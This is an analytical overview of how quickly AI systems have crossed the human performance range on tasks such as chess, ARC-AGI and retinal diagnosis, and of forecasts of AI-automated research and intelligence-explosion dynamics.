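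On the quiz show Jeopardy, IBM's Watson took two or three years to get from the level of the weaker champions to beating Ken Jennings in 2011. AI Impacts guesses that crossing the whole human range would have taken at least a decade, but nobody had measured how a beginner would do. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes the same problem in other tasks, where some programs have competed only against experts, so there is no record of when they passed the average person.

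### Why many crossings took decades

The programs' methods may explain part of the slowness. Early chess programs chose a move by working through the possible replies, the replies to those, and so on. If each position offers 30 legal moves, looking one move further ahead takes about 30 times as much computation. With computing power doubling every two years, each extra move requires nearly ten years of hardware progress. Programs can save time by skipping unpromising lines, but people skip far more of them. AlphaGo made rapid progress once it had learned to do something similar.

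Another possible explanation is that chess makes human differences look larger than they are. Brains evolved for tasks like catching a ball, which requires solving a difficult problem of motion in an instant, but not for arithmetic, and most people struggle to multiply two-digit numbers in their heads. Brains did not evolve for chess either, so a weak player may be using a tiny part of the brain's capacity and playing almost as badly as possible, while a champion has learned to use much more of it. This explanation works less well for driving, because evolution did prepare people to recognise objects and move among them, and self-driving cars still spent years at a level between the worst and the best human drivers.

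Machines can also seem to stay at human level because they are far above it in some respects and far below it in others. A self-driving car has faster reactions than any person but may be worse on an icy road. For years after Deep Blue's victory, people could still beat strong chess programs by steering the game into positions the programs handled badly. The average of very strong and very weak abilities can fall within the human range for a long time, although it would be odd if this happened on every task.

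Or the human range may really be wide, because people are so far above other animals. Suppose that chimpanzees score 10 on some scale of animal intelligence and the best humans score 100. Harmful mutations could then leave a person with half the best humans' ability, a score of 50, which is still far above any chimpanzee. A machine improving at a steady rate would spend most of its time within the human range. This is the reverse of Yudkowsky's picture, but it supports his conclusion that intelligence may be easy to increase, if evolution raised it that far in a few million years with few changes to the brain.

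The choice of examples also exaggerates how slow crossings are. People hold contests between humans and machines only when the outcome is in doubt. Suppose machines take one year to cross the human range on each of ten tasks and forty years on each of ten others, with starting dates spread evenly over a long period. In a random year, a slow crossing is about forty times as likely to be under way as a fast one. Arithmetic, where machines overtook people quickly, rarely appears in lists of examples. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, mentions it as an exception but regards the fast cases as particularly easy or narrow problems.

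### Separating width from speed

A crossing time depends on two things, the width of the range and the speed of progress. If progress comes from multiplying some input such as computing power, the relation is

years = log(width) / log(growth per year)

where the width is the factor by which the input must grow to take a machine from the bottom of the range to the top.

| Width of the range | Input grows fivefold a year | Input doubles every two years |
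|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.4 years | 6.6 years |
| 100 times | 2.9 years | 13.3 years |
| 10,000 times | 5.7 years | 26.6 years |

A crossing that takes about six years could therefore mean that the human range spans a factor of 10,000 at the higher speed, or slightly less than 10 at the lower one. So neither a fast crossing in the 2020s nor a slow one in the twentieth century shows whether Yudkowsky was right about the width of the range. Developers today spend far more on computing power than Samuel could, and they have better methods and more data. The speed may also change during a crossing, for example if machines begin to help with AI research.

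Grace reports that chess programs gain only 30 to 60 Elo points each time their computing power doubles. Crossing the human range, from 800 to 2,882 Elo, through computing power alone would then take 35 to 70 doublings, or 70 to 140 years at one doubling every two years. Chess programs crossed it in 49 years, so hardware must have improved faster than that or programmers must have found better methods, and probably both happened.

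Grace then makes a very rough estimate for brains. If the modest correlation between brain size and intelligence held for much larger brains, doubling a brain's size might add about 300 Elo points. A machine that gained as much from each doubling of its computing power would cross the human range in seven doublings. That would take 14 years at the slower pace, or three years if its computing power grew fivefold a year. This extrapolation deserves little trust, but it shows why general AI might cross the human range much faster than chess programs did, even if the range is equally wide.

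Comparing stages of progress on the same task partly controls for progress being faster on some tasks than on others. Chess programs took almost no time to reach the lower end of the human range, because the first complete program already played like a beginner, but they took 49 years to cross it. Image recognition took at least 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person and only three more to pass a trained one. The chess result fits Grace's view, while the ImageNet result fits Yudkowsky's. Neither comparison is conclusive, since the speed of progress can change between stages, and the chess figures leave out the work that went into inventing computers.

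### Recent tests of reasoning

The ARC-AGI tests allow a more direct comparison, because their designers gave the same puzzles to many members of the public. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must work it out and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require almost no knowledge beyond counting, shapes and the behaviour of simple objects.

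Progress on the first version of ARC-AGI was slow and then very fast. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best score rose from 20 percent in 2020 to only about 34 percent in early 2024, although language models grew more than ten-thousandfold over that time. By the end of 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model had reached 88 percent, at an estimated cost of $20,000 per puzzle. In *H-ARC* (2024), people averaged 64 percent on a public set of the puzzles, with three attempts at each, while the most able people can solve over 97 percent. The puzzle sets were not identical, but AI evidently went from well below the average person to well above within a year. The version of o3 that OpenAI later released scored only 53 percent at its medium setting.

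For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people and kept only puzzles that at least two of them had solved. People succeeded in 75 percent of their attempts at whole puzzles, or 66 percent if each test grid counts separately. *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* (Johnivan, 2025) gives an earlier average of 60 percent. The best AI system scored 3 percent in May 2025. By December, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6 percent, according to ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the tests. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that AI systems later passed the human average, but notes that the people tested were not a representative sample.

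However, the test cannot show when machines finish crossing the human range. The designers also credit humans as a group with 100 percent, because they chose only puzzles that at least two people had solved. No single person earned that score, so a machine could outscore every participant and still fall short of 100 percent.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions, so players must discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests with 458 people. On the 25 public games, 145 of their 342 attempts succeeded, or 42 percent. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest. AI models initially scored close to zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7 in the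 spring of 2026.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* uses this score to compare Astra with other models, because it comes from a standard program that gives every model the same simple means of playing and keeping notes. Astra scored 99.9 percent with another program, which uses OpenAI's features for preserving the model's reasoning between moves. ARC Prize measured both scores, but the average human score of 48 percent is less certain because it is OpenAI's estimate, from *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. If that estimate is roughly right, AI scores rose from almost zero to above the human average in about four months.

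Part of this speed may come from how such games turn skill into a score. Errors add up over a long task. If winning takes ten correct decisions in a row, a player who improves from 60 to 95 percent accuracy on each decision goes from winning 0.6 percent of games to 60 percent. The designers also look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so AI scores start near zero, and developers can then target the new test.

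A player can also score 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 without beating the best human, because the scoring compares the number of actions the player uses on each level with the median among people who completed that level. momom2 complains in *momom2's Shortform* that this hides superhuman play. ARC Prize now lets a player earn up to 115 percent on a level, which leaves little room to distinguish a good player from an extraordinary one. With OpenAI's features, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 percent of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure.

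### Slow progress near expert level

In diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, machines began close to the experts but took a long time to catch up. Doctors diagnose this disease, which damages the back of the eye, from photographs. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, by Johnson, brings together studies in which eye specialists recognised 82 percent of diseased eyes on average and correctly cleared 95 percent of healthy ones. A 1996 program recognised 88 percent but cleared only 84 percent. In late 2016, Google's program matched a group of eight specialists, recognising 97.5 percent of diseased eyes and clearing 93.4 percent of healthy ones. Johnson puts the delay at around ten years, although the two programs are twenty years apart.

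Matching specialists in one study did not show that programs would match them in clinics. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a trial of seven programs on images from nearly 24,000 American veterans. The programs recognised between 51 and 86 percent of cases, and most did no better than human graders. Cameras and patients differ between clinics, so a program that does well on the images its developers chose may do worse elsewhere. The date when machines cross the human range at this kind of skill therefore depends on where they are tested.

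### Beyond the best human

Chess programs improved at nearly the same pace before and after they reached the level of the best human player. They gained about 2,100 Elo points in the 49 years up to 2006, or 43 a year. By July 2020 the best program had a rating of 3,558, a gain of another 656 points in 14 years, or 47 a year. The early ratings are unreliable, but these figures give no evidence that human level was a natural barrier or a launching point for machines, since either should have changed the pace of progress.

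Progress on other tasks followed different patterns. Image recognition improved more slowly after 2015, as error rates approached zero. In draughts, researchers proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so even a perfect program can do no better than draw against a perfect opponent. Go programs improved quickly. Five months after the match with Ke Jie, a new version of AlphaGo won 89 of 100 games against the old one, a gain of about 360 Elo points. But this followed two years of equally striking progress, and the new version had learned entirely by playing against itself. A better training method is a simpler explanation for the gain than the program having just passed the human champion.

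These cases therefore offer no support for the idea that passing the best human is enough to cause a jump. They are only weak evidence against a jump in AI research, because a chess program's skill doesn't help write better chess programs. They do show that the best human performance is often far below what is possible, and that recent systems can go from below average to well above it within a year.

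Grace also argues that if general ability consists of many narrow skills, and machines cross the human range slowly and at different times in each, overall ability should not rise much faster than the separate skills do. This argument was more persuasive when every game had its own program. A single language model now performs many tasks, so one improvement in training can raise many skills at once, and machines may cross the human range in several of them at around the same time.

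Even so, a machine that beats the best human on one test may not do so on others. Chinook could play only draughts. Astra is far more general, but its score on the same games rose from 62.7 to 99.9 percent when the way it kept track of its reasoning was changed, so the score depends on the setup as well as the model. ARC Prize does not regard Astra as an artificial general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas a scientist often has to decide which problem is worth solving and may wait years to learn whether the answer was right. If a job requires ten skills, and machines overtake the best people in one more of them each year, nine years will pass between the first overtaking and the last.

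## From human differences to faster AI research

Forecasters who expect machines to take over AI research need to know how much faster the research would go if the machines were better at it than any person. They usually start by estimating how much more an outstanding human researcher achieves than an ordinary one, and then assume that such machines would bring further gains of the same kind.

### Research taste

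The best-developed forecast of this kind is the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a computer model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. It separates coding ability, which determines how quickly a company can set up its experiments, from research taste, which is skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

Suppose a company has enough computing power for 100 experiments a month, and its researchers find a useful improvement in two of them. Faster programmers will not help once the computers are always busy. Researchers with twice the taste would find four improvements with the same computers, so doubling taste is worth as much as doubling the number of experiments. The model uses this relation directly:

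research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Throughput is the rate at which the company completes experiments. It depends on coding and computing power, and more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. Once AI does the coding, further improvements in coding help less and less because the company is short of computing power. The forecasters therefore expect any rapid progress after that point to come mostly from better taste.

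In the model's three stages, AI takes over all of a company's coding, then its taste rises to match that of the best human researcher, and finally its taste surpasses that level. Throughout, the company's taste is the average across all its human and AI workers. AI systems start by replacing the people with the least taste, so the average rises slowly at first, then much faster once AI has better taste than nearly everyone.

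The forecasters had no direct record of how quickly machines gain taste, so they looked at how quickly machines had crossed the human range on other measures. Crossing it took anywhere from a few years for naming objects in photographs to half a century for chess, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a large factor.

Taste strongly affects such forecasts. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, leaves out superhuman taste. METR acknowledges that progress could be faster than its model predicts if such taste made AI development far more efficient.

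### How much better the best researchers are

The AI Futures Model gives a researcher at the 99.9th percentile 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. On a bell curve, that person is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. These standard deviations measure variation in taste among AI researchers, a highly selected group, so they can't be converted into IQ points.

An earlier survey had produced a similar number. For *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to imagine two versions of their company, one where everyone was as good as the best person there and one where everyone was as good as the median person. The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times as fast in the first company as in the second. When the comparison covered only research taste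 and left out engineering skill, the median answer was 3.25 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 for the overall figure before they saw the answers.

Another small survey, with 12 respondents, gives some evidence on whether the benefit of ability tails off near the top. If each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, the top researcher should have a little over twice the taste of someone at the 90th percentile, who is about 1.3 standard deviations above the median. If the benefit tails off, the gap should be smaller. The forecasters compared the gain per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top with the gain per standard deviation between the median and the top. The ratio was 1.01 if the respondents had 1,000 researchers in mind and 0.95 if they had 100, because the best of 1,000 people is further from the median than the best of 100. Both ratios are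 close to 1, so the answers give no sign that gains shrink much within the human range.

With 8 and 12 respondents, replacing a few of them could have changed these results considerably. They were also judging colleagues by reputation. Nobody had given a large group of researchers the same problem and the same computing power and compared their progress. A researcher with a reputation for good taste may have received the most promising projects, the best collaborators and the largest share of the computing power, all of which would make each experiment look more valuable.

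Such answers also depend on how the question is asked. In a survey that Kokotajlo and Lifland cite, five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined having 30 AI copies of each colleague, all working 30 times as fast. Asked for the overall effect, they said on average that progress would be about 5 times as fast. But they also estimated the separate sources of the gain, such as fewer bugs and better priorities, and multiplying those estimates together gave 14 times.

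Another difficulty is that the best researchers already direct other people. The AI Futures Model averages taste over all staff, so one outstanding person in a company of 1,000 hardly affects the result. On a curve with the model's figures, average taste is only about 1.09 times the median, and bringing everyone up to the top level would multiply the average by 3.4. If the best researcher already chose most of the company's experiments, it would already have much of that benefit, and machines with equal taste would add far less.

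Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for some of this in their earlier forecast. They guessed that a real company is halfway, on a multiplicative scale, between a company of median researchers and a company of the best. The remaining gain is then the square root of 6.25, or 2.5. The same reasoning would reduce the gain from taste alone from 3.25 to 1.8. Two reasonable ways of averaging people therefore give 3.4 and 1.8 for roughly the same improvement, even without extending the curve beyond the human range.

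### Extending the curve beyond people

To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the top researcher is exactly three standard deviations above the median. If each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, that factor is the cube root of 3.7, or about 1.55. Nine standard deviations then multiply taste by 3.7 cubed, or about 50.

The AI Futures Project defines a "superintelligent AI researcher" as one whose lead over the company's best person is twice that person's lead over the median. If the best person is three standard deviations above the median, the AI would be nine above it. A bell curve would put the best of eight billion people only a little over six standard deviations above the median, so there has never been a person at nine with whom to test the curve.

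The next table shows how much the results depend on the gain staying constant. All columns use the same gain, 55 percent per step, up to three standard deviations above the median. Beyond that, each step's percentage gain is a tenth smaller than the previous step's in one of the last two columns, and a quarter smaller in the other.

| Standard deviations above the median | Constant gain | Gain shrinks by a tenth each step | Gain shrinks by a quarter each step |
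|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 times | 3.7 times | 3.7 times |
| 6 | 14 times | 11 times | 8 times |
| 9 | 51 times | 26 times | 12 times |
| 12 | 187 times | 49 times | 14 times |
| No limit | No limit | About 300 times | About 16 times |

A shrinkage of a tenth halves the result at nine standard deviations and creates a ceiling where there was none. No survey of human researchers could rule out this shrinkage, because the columns differ only beyond the range of living people. Even with it, the result is 26 times the median researcher's taste and seven times the best researcher's. Modestly diminishing returns would weaken the forecast, but they would not make the gains above human level small.

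The AI Futures Model places a limit on taste. Its gains follow the constant curve closely around the human range and fall below it as taste approaches the limit. But the height of such a limit is mostly guesswork. In the earlier forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that the best possible mind would be at least 1,000 times as good at selecting experiments as the top human. With a constant gain of 1.55 times per standard deviation, a mind 1,000 times as good would be about 16 standard deviations beyond the top human. If gains shrank by a tenth with each standard deviation, no mind could reach even 100 times the top human's taste.

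They reasoned that human taste seems to vary widely, with no sign of clustering near a maximum, and that the best person alive is unlikely to be exactly at the limit. A million Earths would probably contain someone better, perhaps ten times better. Machines could also differ from people in size, learning method and design. This is a good argument that taste can exceed the best human's, but it gives little indication of how far. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the argument as highly speculative.

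As in Shockley's model of scientific output, success rates can't exceed 100%, which also limits the gains from better taste. If the company that finds two useful improvements in every 100 experiments had taste 50 times as good, every experiment would succeed. Any further gain would have to come from larger improvements, or from fewer and cheaper experiments.

Returns to intelligence might also increase above the human level. The best human researchers have already had years to find the ideas within their reach, while the first machine better than all of them would find ideas that had been out of everyone's reach. If this effect is real, the gap between the best and the tenth-best researcher should already be larger than the gaps between people lower down. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, suspects that comparing the best with the tenth-best would raise the estimated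 returns. The existing surveys can't test this because they compare only the median, the 90th percentile and the top.

### Turning quality into numbers of researchers

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden instead express every improvement in AI software as an equivalent increase in the number of researchers working in parallel. This lets them use estimates of how much faster a field advances when more people join it.

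Davidson has illustrated the conversion with invented numbers. Suppose that making researchers one standard deviation better speeds up progress as much as tripling their number, and that tripling their number makes progress 1.5 times as fast. He assumes that each further standard deviation brings the same proportional increase. Researchers who are four standard deviations better would then make progress about 5 times as fast, which the model treats as equivalent to having 81 times as many researchers.

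The report itself uses other values. In its central case, it assumes that the pace of progress rises in proportion to the number of researchers raised to the power 0.3. This exponent is the product of two estimates: 0.6, which allows for people getting in one another's way or duplicating work, and 0.5, which allows for research depending on computing power as well as thought. Doubling the number of researchers then makes progress 23 percent faster, and tripling it makes progress 39 percent faster. Davidson and Houlden consider exponents from 0.15 to 0.6, for which the gain from tripling would range from 18 to 93 percent.

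For quality, Davidson and Houlden start from training efficiency rather than standard deviations. If better software halves the computing power needed to train a given model, a company can use the saving to train a more capable one. They ask how many doublings of the number of researchers would be as useful as that improvement. Small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. They give more weight to the experiments and settle on 2. Doubling training efficiency is then as useful as having four times as many researchers, and makes progress about 52 percent faster.

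Davidson later checked this value against the survey of eight researchers. Under his central assumptions, ten times as much effective computing power for training (counting better software as extra hardware) should make AI researchers advance their field 4 times as fast. He combined the survey with AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of how much effective computing power separates a weaker human expert from a stronger one, and got only 2.2 times. He concluded that he might have given too much weight to quality. However, the 2.2 figure may be too low, because Greenblatt assumed that a company would use part of the gain for more copies and faster thinking.

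Whether Davidson and Houlden's central case leads to an explosion depends on the exchange rate between quality and quantity, for which two rough methods give values almost a factor of two apart. A factor of 2.2 implies that doubling training efficiency is worth about 1.1 doublings of researchers instead of 2. They estimate that AI software would double 1.2 times for each doubling of research effort, which is just enough for progress to accelerate. If nothing else in their calculation changed, the lower value would reduce 1.2 to about 0.7, and progress would slow down.

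### Whether numbers can replace quality

Yudkowsky would object to the conversion itself. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he ranks adding more minds below making minds larger or faster, and ranks both below making minds better. Separate minds lose a lot when they share their thoughts. A single larger mind can hold a whole problem at once, and a better mind may see a solution that no number of ordinary minds would find.

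One of his examples is a chess game played over the internet in 1999. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played against "the World", a team of tens of thousands of people who discussed each move and then voted on it. Four young chess experts suggested moves. The game lasted four months, and Kasparov won after 62 moves. If numbers could easily make up for quality, a team that large, with that much time, should have beaten him.

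Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions during the game and so could see its plans and analysis, while the team could not see his. He therefore considers the game much weaker evidence than he first thought. The evidence has two other weaknesses. Voting is a crude way to combine many players' knowledge, since a strong player's vote counts for no more than a beginner's. The World also played far better than its average member could have alone, which suggests that discussion and numbers helped a good deal.

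The number of ordinary researchers needed to match a very good one depends on how hard the problem is for an ordinary researcher. Suppose a very good researcher has a 10 percent chance of solving a problem in a year. If an ordinary researcher has a 5 percent chance, two working independently do about as well. At 1 percent it takes about ten, and at 0.1 percent about 105. If an ordinary researcher has no chance, as may be true of the hardest problems, no number is enough.

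Davidson accepts that perhaps no number of average researchers could equal a genius. He answers that the method only needs to compare researchers with others who are slightly better, where greater numbers can plausibly make up the difference. It finds how much each small step in quality speeds up progress, then multiplies these speedups together. The very large numbers of "researchers" that result are only an accounting device.

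Taken literally, those numbers can become absurd. With an exponent of 0.3, making progress 3.7 times as fast takes 78 times as many researchers, and making it 50 times as fast takes nearly half a million times as many. Davidson agrees that adding so many real people would stop helping long before then. He hopes that the error of assuming they would keep helping cancels the error of treating quality as quantity. The errors cancel if each further step in quality speeds up research as much as the steps within the human range do, which is the same assumption behind the constant column in the table. Converting quality into a number of researchers therefore leaves the extrapolation as uncertain as before.

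The AI Futures Project considers parallel workers a much less natural unit than taste. The choice of unit affects what evidence a forecaster looks for: with taste, it is how much better the best researchers are at choosing experiments, and with workers, it is how fast software improved as the field grew. Historical data are better for the growth of the field, but they come mostly from adding people of similar ability, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a much better mind.

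The forecasts are closer to Yudkowsky's view on the value of speed compared with numbers. The table shows the forecast speedup in AI research from each change, with the available computing power held constant.

| Change | Kokotajlo and Lifland | Forethought |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast | 7 times | 5.5 times |
| There are 30 times as many researchers | 3 times | 2.8 times |
| Everyone becomes as good as the best | 2.5 times | Not estimated separately |

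In both forecasts, speed matters about twice as much as the number of researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland also estimate that raising every researcher to the level of the best would help almost as much as having 30 times as many, even though this improvement stays within the human range. Because copies of one mind share its blind spots, they think lack of variety would slow research to between about 0.3 and 0.95 times the speed it would otherwise reach. A thousand identical researchers with excellent taste could all overlook a good idea that a weaker but more varied group might find.

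### Testing the taste of machines

By late 2026, researchers could test machines directly as well as compare people. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) set eight machine learning research problems, such as choosing training text for a small language model. The AI system under test decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, but was not allowed to write the code. A second AI system, the same one in every test, carried out the experiments so that the tested system's coding skill would not affect the result.

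Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard. They measured taste by the computing time saved. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and a machine reached it in 20, the machine had twice the expert's taste. Taste plays a very similar role in the AI Futures Model, where it multiplies the value of each experiment.

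Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 times the expert standard, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. Since December 2025, the leading models' scores have doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any one model's score, because results often differed by a factor of ten or more between problems.

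The acceleration disappears when progress is measured by the quality of the final results, where the leading models have improved at a steady rate, doubling every 14.6 months. The two measures can differ because progress on a problem usually slows down with time. Suppose an expert's score is 1 after 10 hours, 2 after 20 and 3 after 40, and a machine is always one point ahead. The machine reaches 3 in half the time, so measured by speed it has twice the expert's taste, but its final score of 4 is only a third higher. A claim that one researcher is "twice as good" as another can therefore describe quite a small difference in results. The 3.7 in the AI Futures Model is ambiguous in the same way, since survey respondents could have had either comparison in mind.

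The machines won using mainly known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the machines' submissions, and it found none with a major component that was new to the research literature. It found none among the human submissions either, so careful use of known methods may be the best strategy for anyone with 40 hours of computing time. The best human researchers were better than the machines at judging whether a result was real. They measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, which Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely did.

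Real research also seldom comes with a clear score. On versions of four of the problems that hid the scoring method, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, scored 0.54, down from 1.12. The experts had not attempted these harder versions, so the lower score understates how well the model would compare with them. The drop was also not statistically significant, since there were only four problems.

When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments instead of waiting, its taste in choosing experiments rose by an estimated 38 percent, although the margin of error includes no gain, and the total cost rose by 53 percent. The model began to write down numerical predictions before an experiment and to decide in advance when to abandon it. If this effect is real, a company short of computing power for experiments could spend some of its remaining budget on thinking about them, which would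 be hard to classify as either adding researchers or improving them.

The new results change the forecasts substantially. In the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model, improvements in taste alone made progress keep accelerating in 38 percent of simulations. With Kokotajlo's preferred values from August 2026, the share was 51 percent. When Jaffe and Sherburn replaced his estimate of how quickly taste improves with their own, which is nearly twice as high, the share rose to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the recent trend continues and that results from a single chip carry over to the much larger experiments at leading companies.

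It also assumes that machines are improving as fast at choosing problems as at designing experiments. *TasteVal* gave every participant the problem, so it did not test this part of taste. Choosing problems well may be what makes the best human researchers so valuable to the people they direct. If a machine designed experiments eight times as well as a top researcher but chose problems a quarter as valuable, it would make progress only twice as fast.

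## Whether gains would sustain themselves after human level

Even if machines choose and run experiments far better than any person, AI research will not necessarily keep accelerating. It will do so only if each improvement speeds up research by more than the next improvement gets harder to find. If difficulty rises faster, each improvement takes longer than the last.

### A worked example

Suppose the first improvement takes a year, and each improvement makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each improvement needs twice as much work as the one before, the second takes 2/1.5 times as long as the first, or 16 months, and the third takes more than 21 months. If each needs only 1.2 times as much work, the second takes 1.2/1.5 times as long as the first, or less than ten months, and the third takes less than eight.

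In the faster case, the steps shrink so quickly that their total length is finite:

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

All the improvements, however many there are, fit into five years. No real process could make infinitely many improvements by a fixed date, so the assumptions must fail at some point. One likely reason is that training or testing a new system takes some time, so a step cannot become arbitrarily short. In the last column of the table, no step takes less than a month.

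| Improvements made | Research speed | Work doubles each time | Work rises 1.2 times | Work rises 1.2 times, with a one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 5 | 7.6 | 9.6 years | 3.4 years | 3.4 years |
| 10 | 58 | 50 years | 4.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 20 | 3,325 | 943 years | 4.9 years | 5.3 years |

With the one-month minimum, the machines make only 16 improvements in the first five years, and the finite limit disappears. They then continue at one improvement a month. Twelve improvements of 50 percent multiply their research capacity by about 130 every year, so progress is still fast without the limit. In the column where the work doubles, progress slows but never stops.

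### Yudkowsky's *k* and the returns to research

Yudkowsky uses a number, *k*, borrowed from Fermi's nuclear pile, to describe how much further gain each gain in ability makes possible. He does not estimate *k*, but he sketches three cases.

With *k* below 1, he imagines an "intelligence fizzle", in which an AI that puts an amount of thinking *w* into improving itself gains only log(*w*). If *w* is 1,000, the gain is about 6.9, and adding that to the next round of thinking raises the result by less than 0.01. With *k* slightly above 1, AI gradually takes over more of the world's intellectual work and the economy grows faster, perhaps doubling in a month to a year. With *k* far above 1, a single AI improves rapidly by rewriting its software or obtaining more computers, without waiting for new chip factories.

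Later researchers have mostly used the returns to research, *r*, because they can estimate it from data. It is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the worked example, *r* settles at about 0.6 if the work doubles with each step and at about 2.2 if it grows by a factor of 1.2. It is exactly 1 if the work grows by a factor of 1.5, because research then speeds up just enough to keep pace with the added work.

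The two measures differ in what happens on either side of 1. If *k* stays below 1, the gains add up to a finite total, like the neutrons in a dying chain reaction. If *k* is constant and above 1, and rounds are of equal length, growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, progress slows, but the total can still grow without limit. If *r* is above 1, growth in the simplest models is faster than exponential and reaches infinity at a definite date.

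Economists usually derive *r* from an equation for the rate of progress:

rate of progress = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of AI software, R is research effort, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work, and β is larger the faster ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, R rises in proportion to A, so the rate of progress is proportional to A^(1+λ−β). Percentage growth then accelerates if λ is greater than β, which means that the returns to research, λ/β, are above 1.

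The philosopher Toby Ord uses the letter *r* for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, which is a different quantity from the returns to research. The two are above 1 in the same cases, but their values are not interchangeable. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the returns to research are 1.2 and Ord's exponent is 1.1. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, the returns are again 1.2 but the exponent is 1.05. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), avoids the confusion by calling the exponent γ.

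Estimates of the returns to research fall on both sides of 1. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. The same research found a median above 1 in several other fields, but the data were too weak to rule out values below 1. Other estimates are 1.26 for computer vision, with a range of 0.73 to 2.09, and 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. Progress would be expected to slow down if returns matched the chess estimate and to accelerate if they matched the language model estimate.

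### Chalmers, Thorstad and diminishing returns

Chalmers's proportionality thesis in effect assumes that gains do not shrink from one generation of machines to the next, and a small departure from this assumption is enough to turn an explosion into a modest improvement. Suppose each machine can design a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself. After a hundred generations, intelligence is nearly 14,000 times its starting level. But if each percentage gain is only nine tenths of the one before (10 percent, then 9, then 8.1), intelligence never reaches 2.7 times its starting level.

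Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the gains would probably shrink. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

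These examples show that ideas get harder to find, but not that AI research would slow down. Ideas also get harder to find in the fast column of the worked example, where each improvement needs 20 percent more work than the last. A new drug does little to speed up the search for other drugs, whereas a better AI system could do more of the next round of AI research. Whether AI research slows down depends on how fast the difficulty rises compared with research capacity.

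In Thorstad's example of computer chips, capacity doubled about every two years under Moore's law, but the industry had to increase its research effort about 18-fold to keep this up from 1971 to 2014. Capacity doubled about 21 times in that period while research effort doubled about four times, so each doubling of effort went with roughly five doublings of capacity. If researchers had been programs whose output rose in proportion to chip capacity, progress would have accelerated enormously despite the falling productivity of research.

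But doubling a chip's capacity may do much less than double the research ability of a program that runs on it. With five doublings of capacity per doubling of effort, progress accelerates only if each doubling of capacity raises research ability by more than about 15 percent. Thorstad asks writers who claim that intelligence has already grown by many orders of magnitude to be this clear about what they mean by "intelligence". The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper adds that AI systems have improved much more slowly than their hardware. It also attributes to the philosopher Nick Bostrom the premise that roughly constant design effort doubled capacity every 18 months, and points out that chip companies were using more and more effort.

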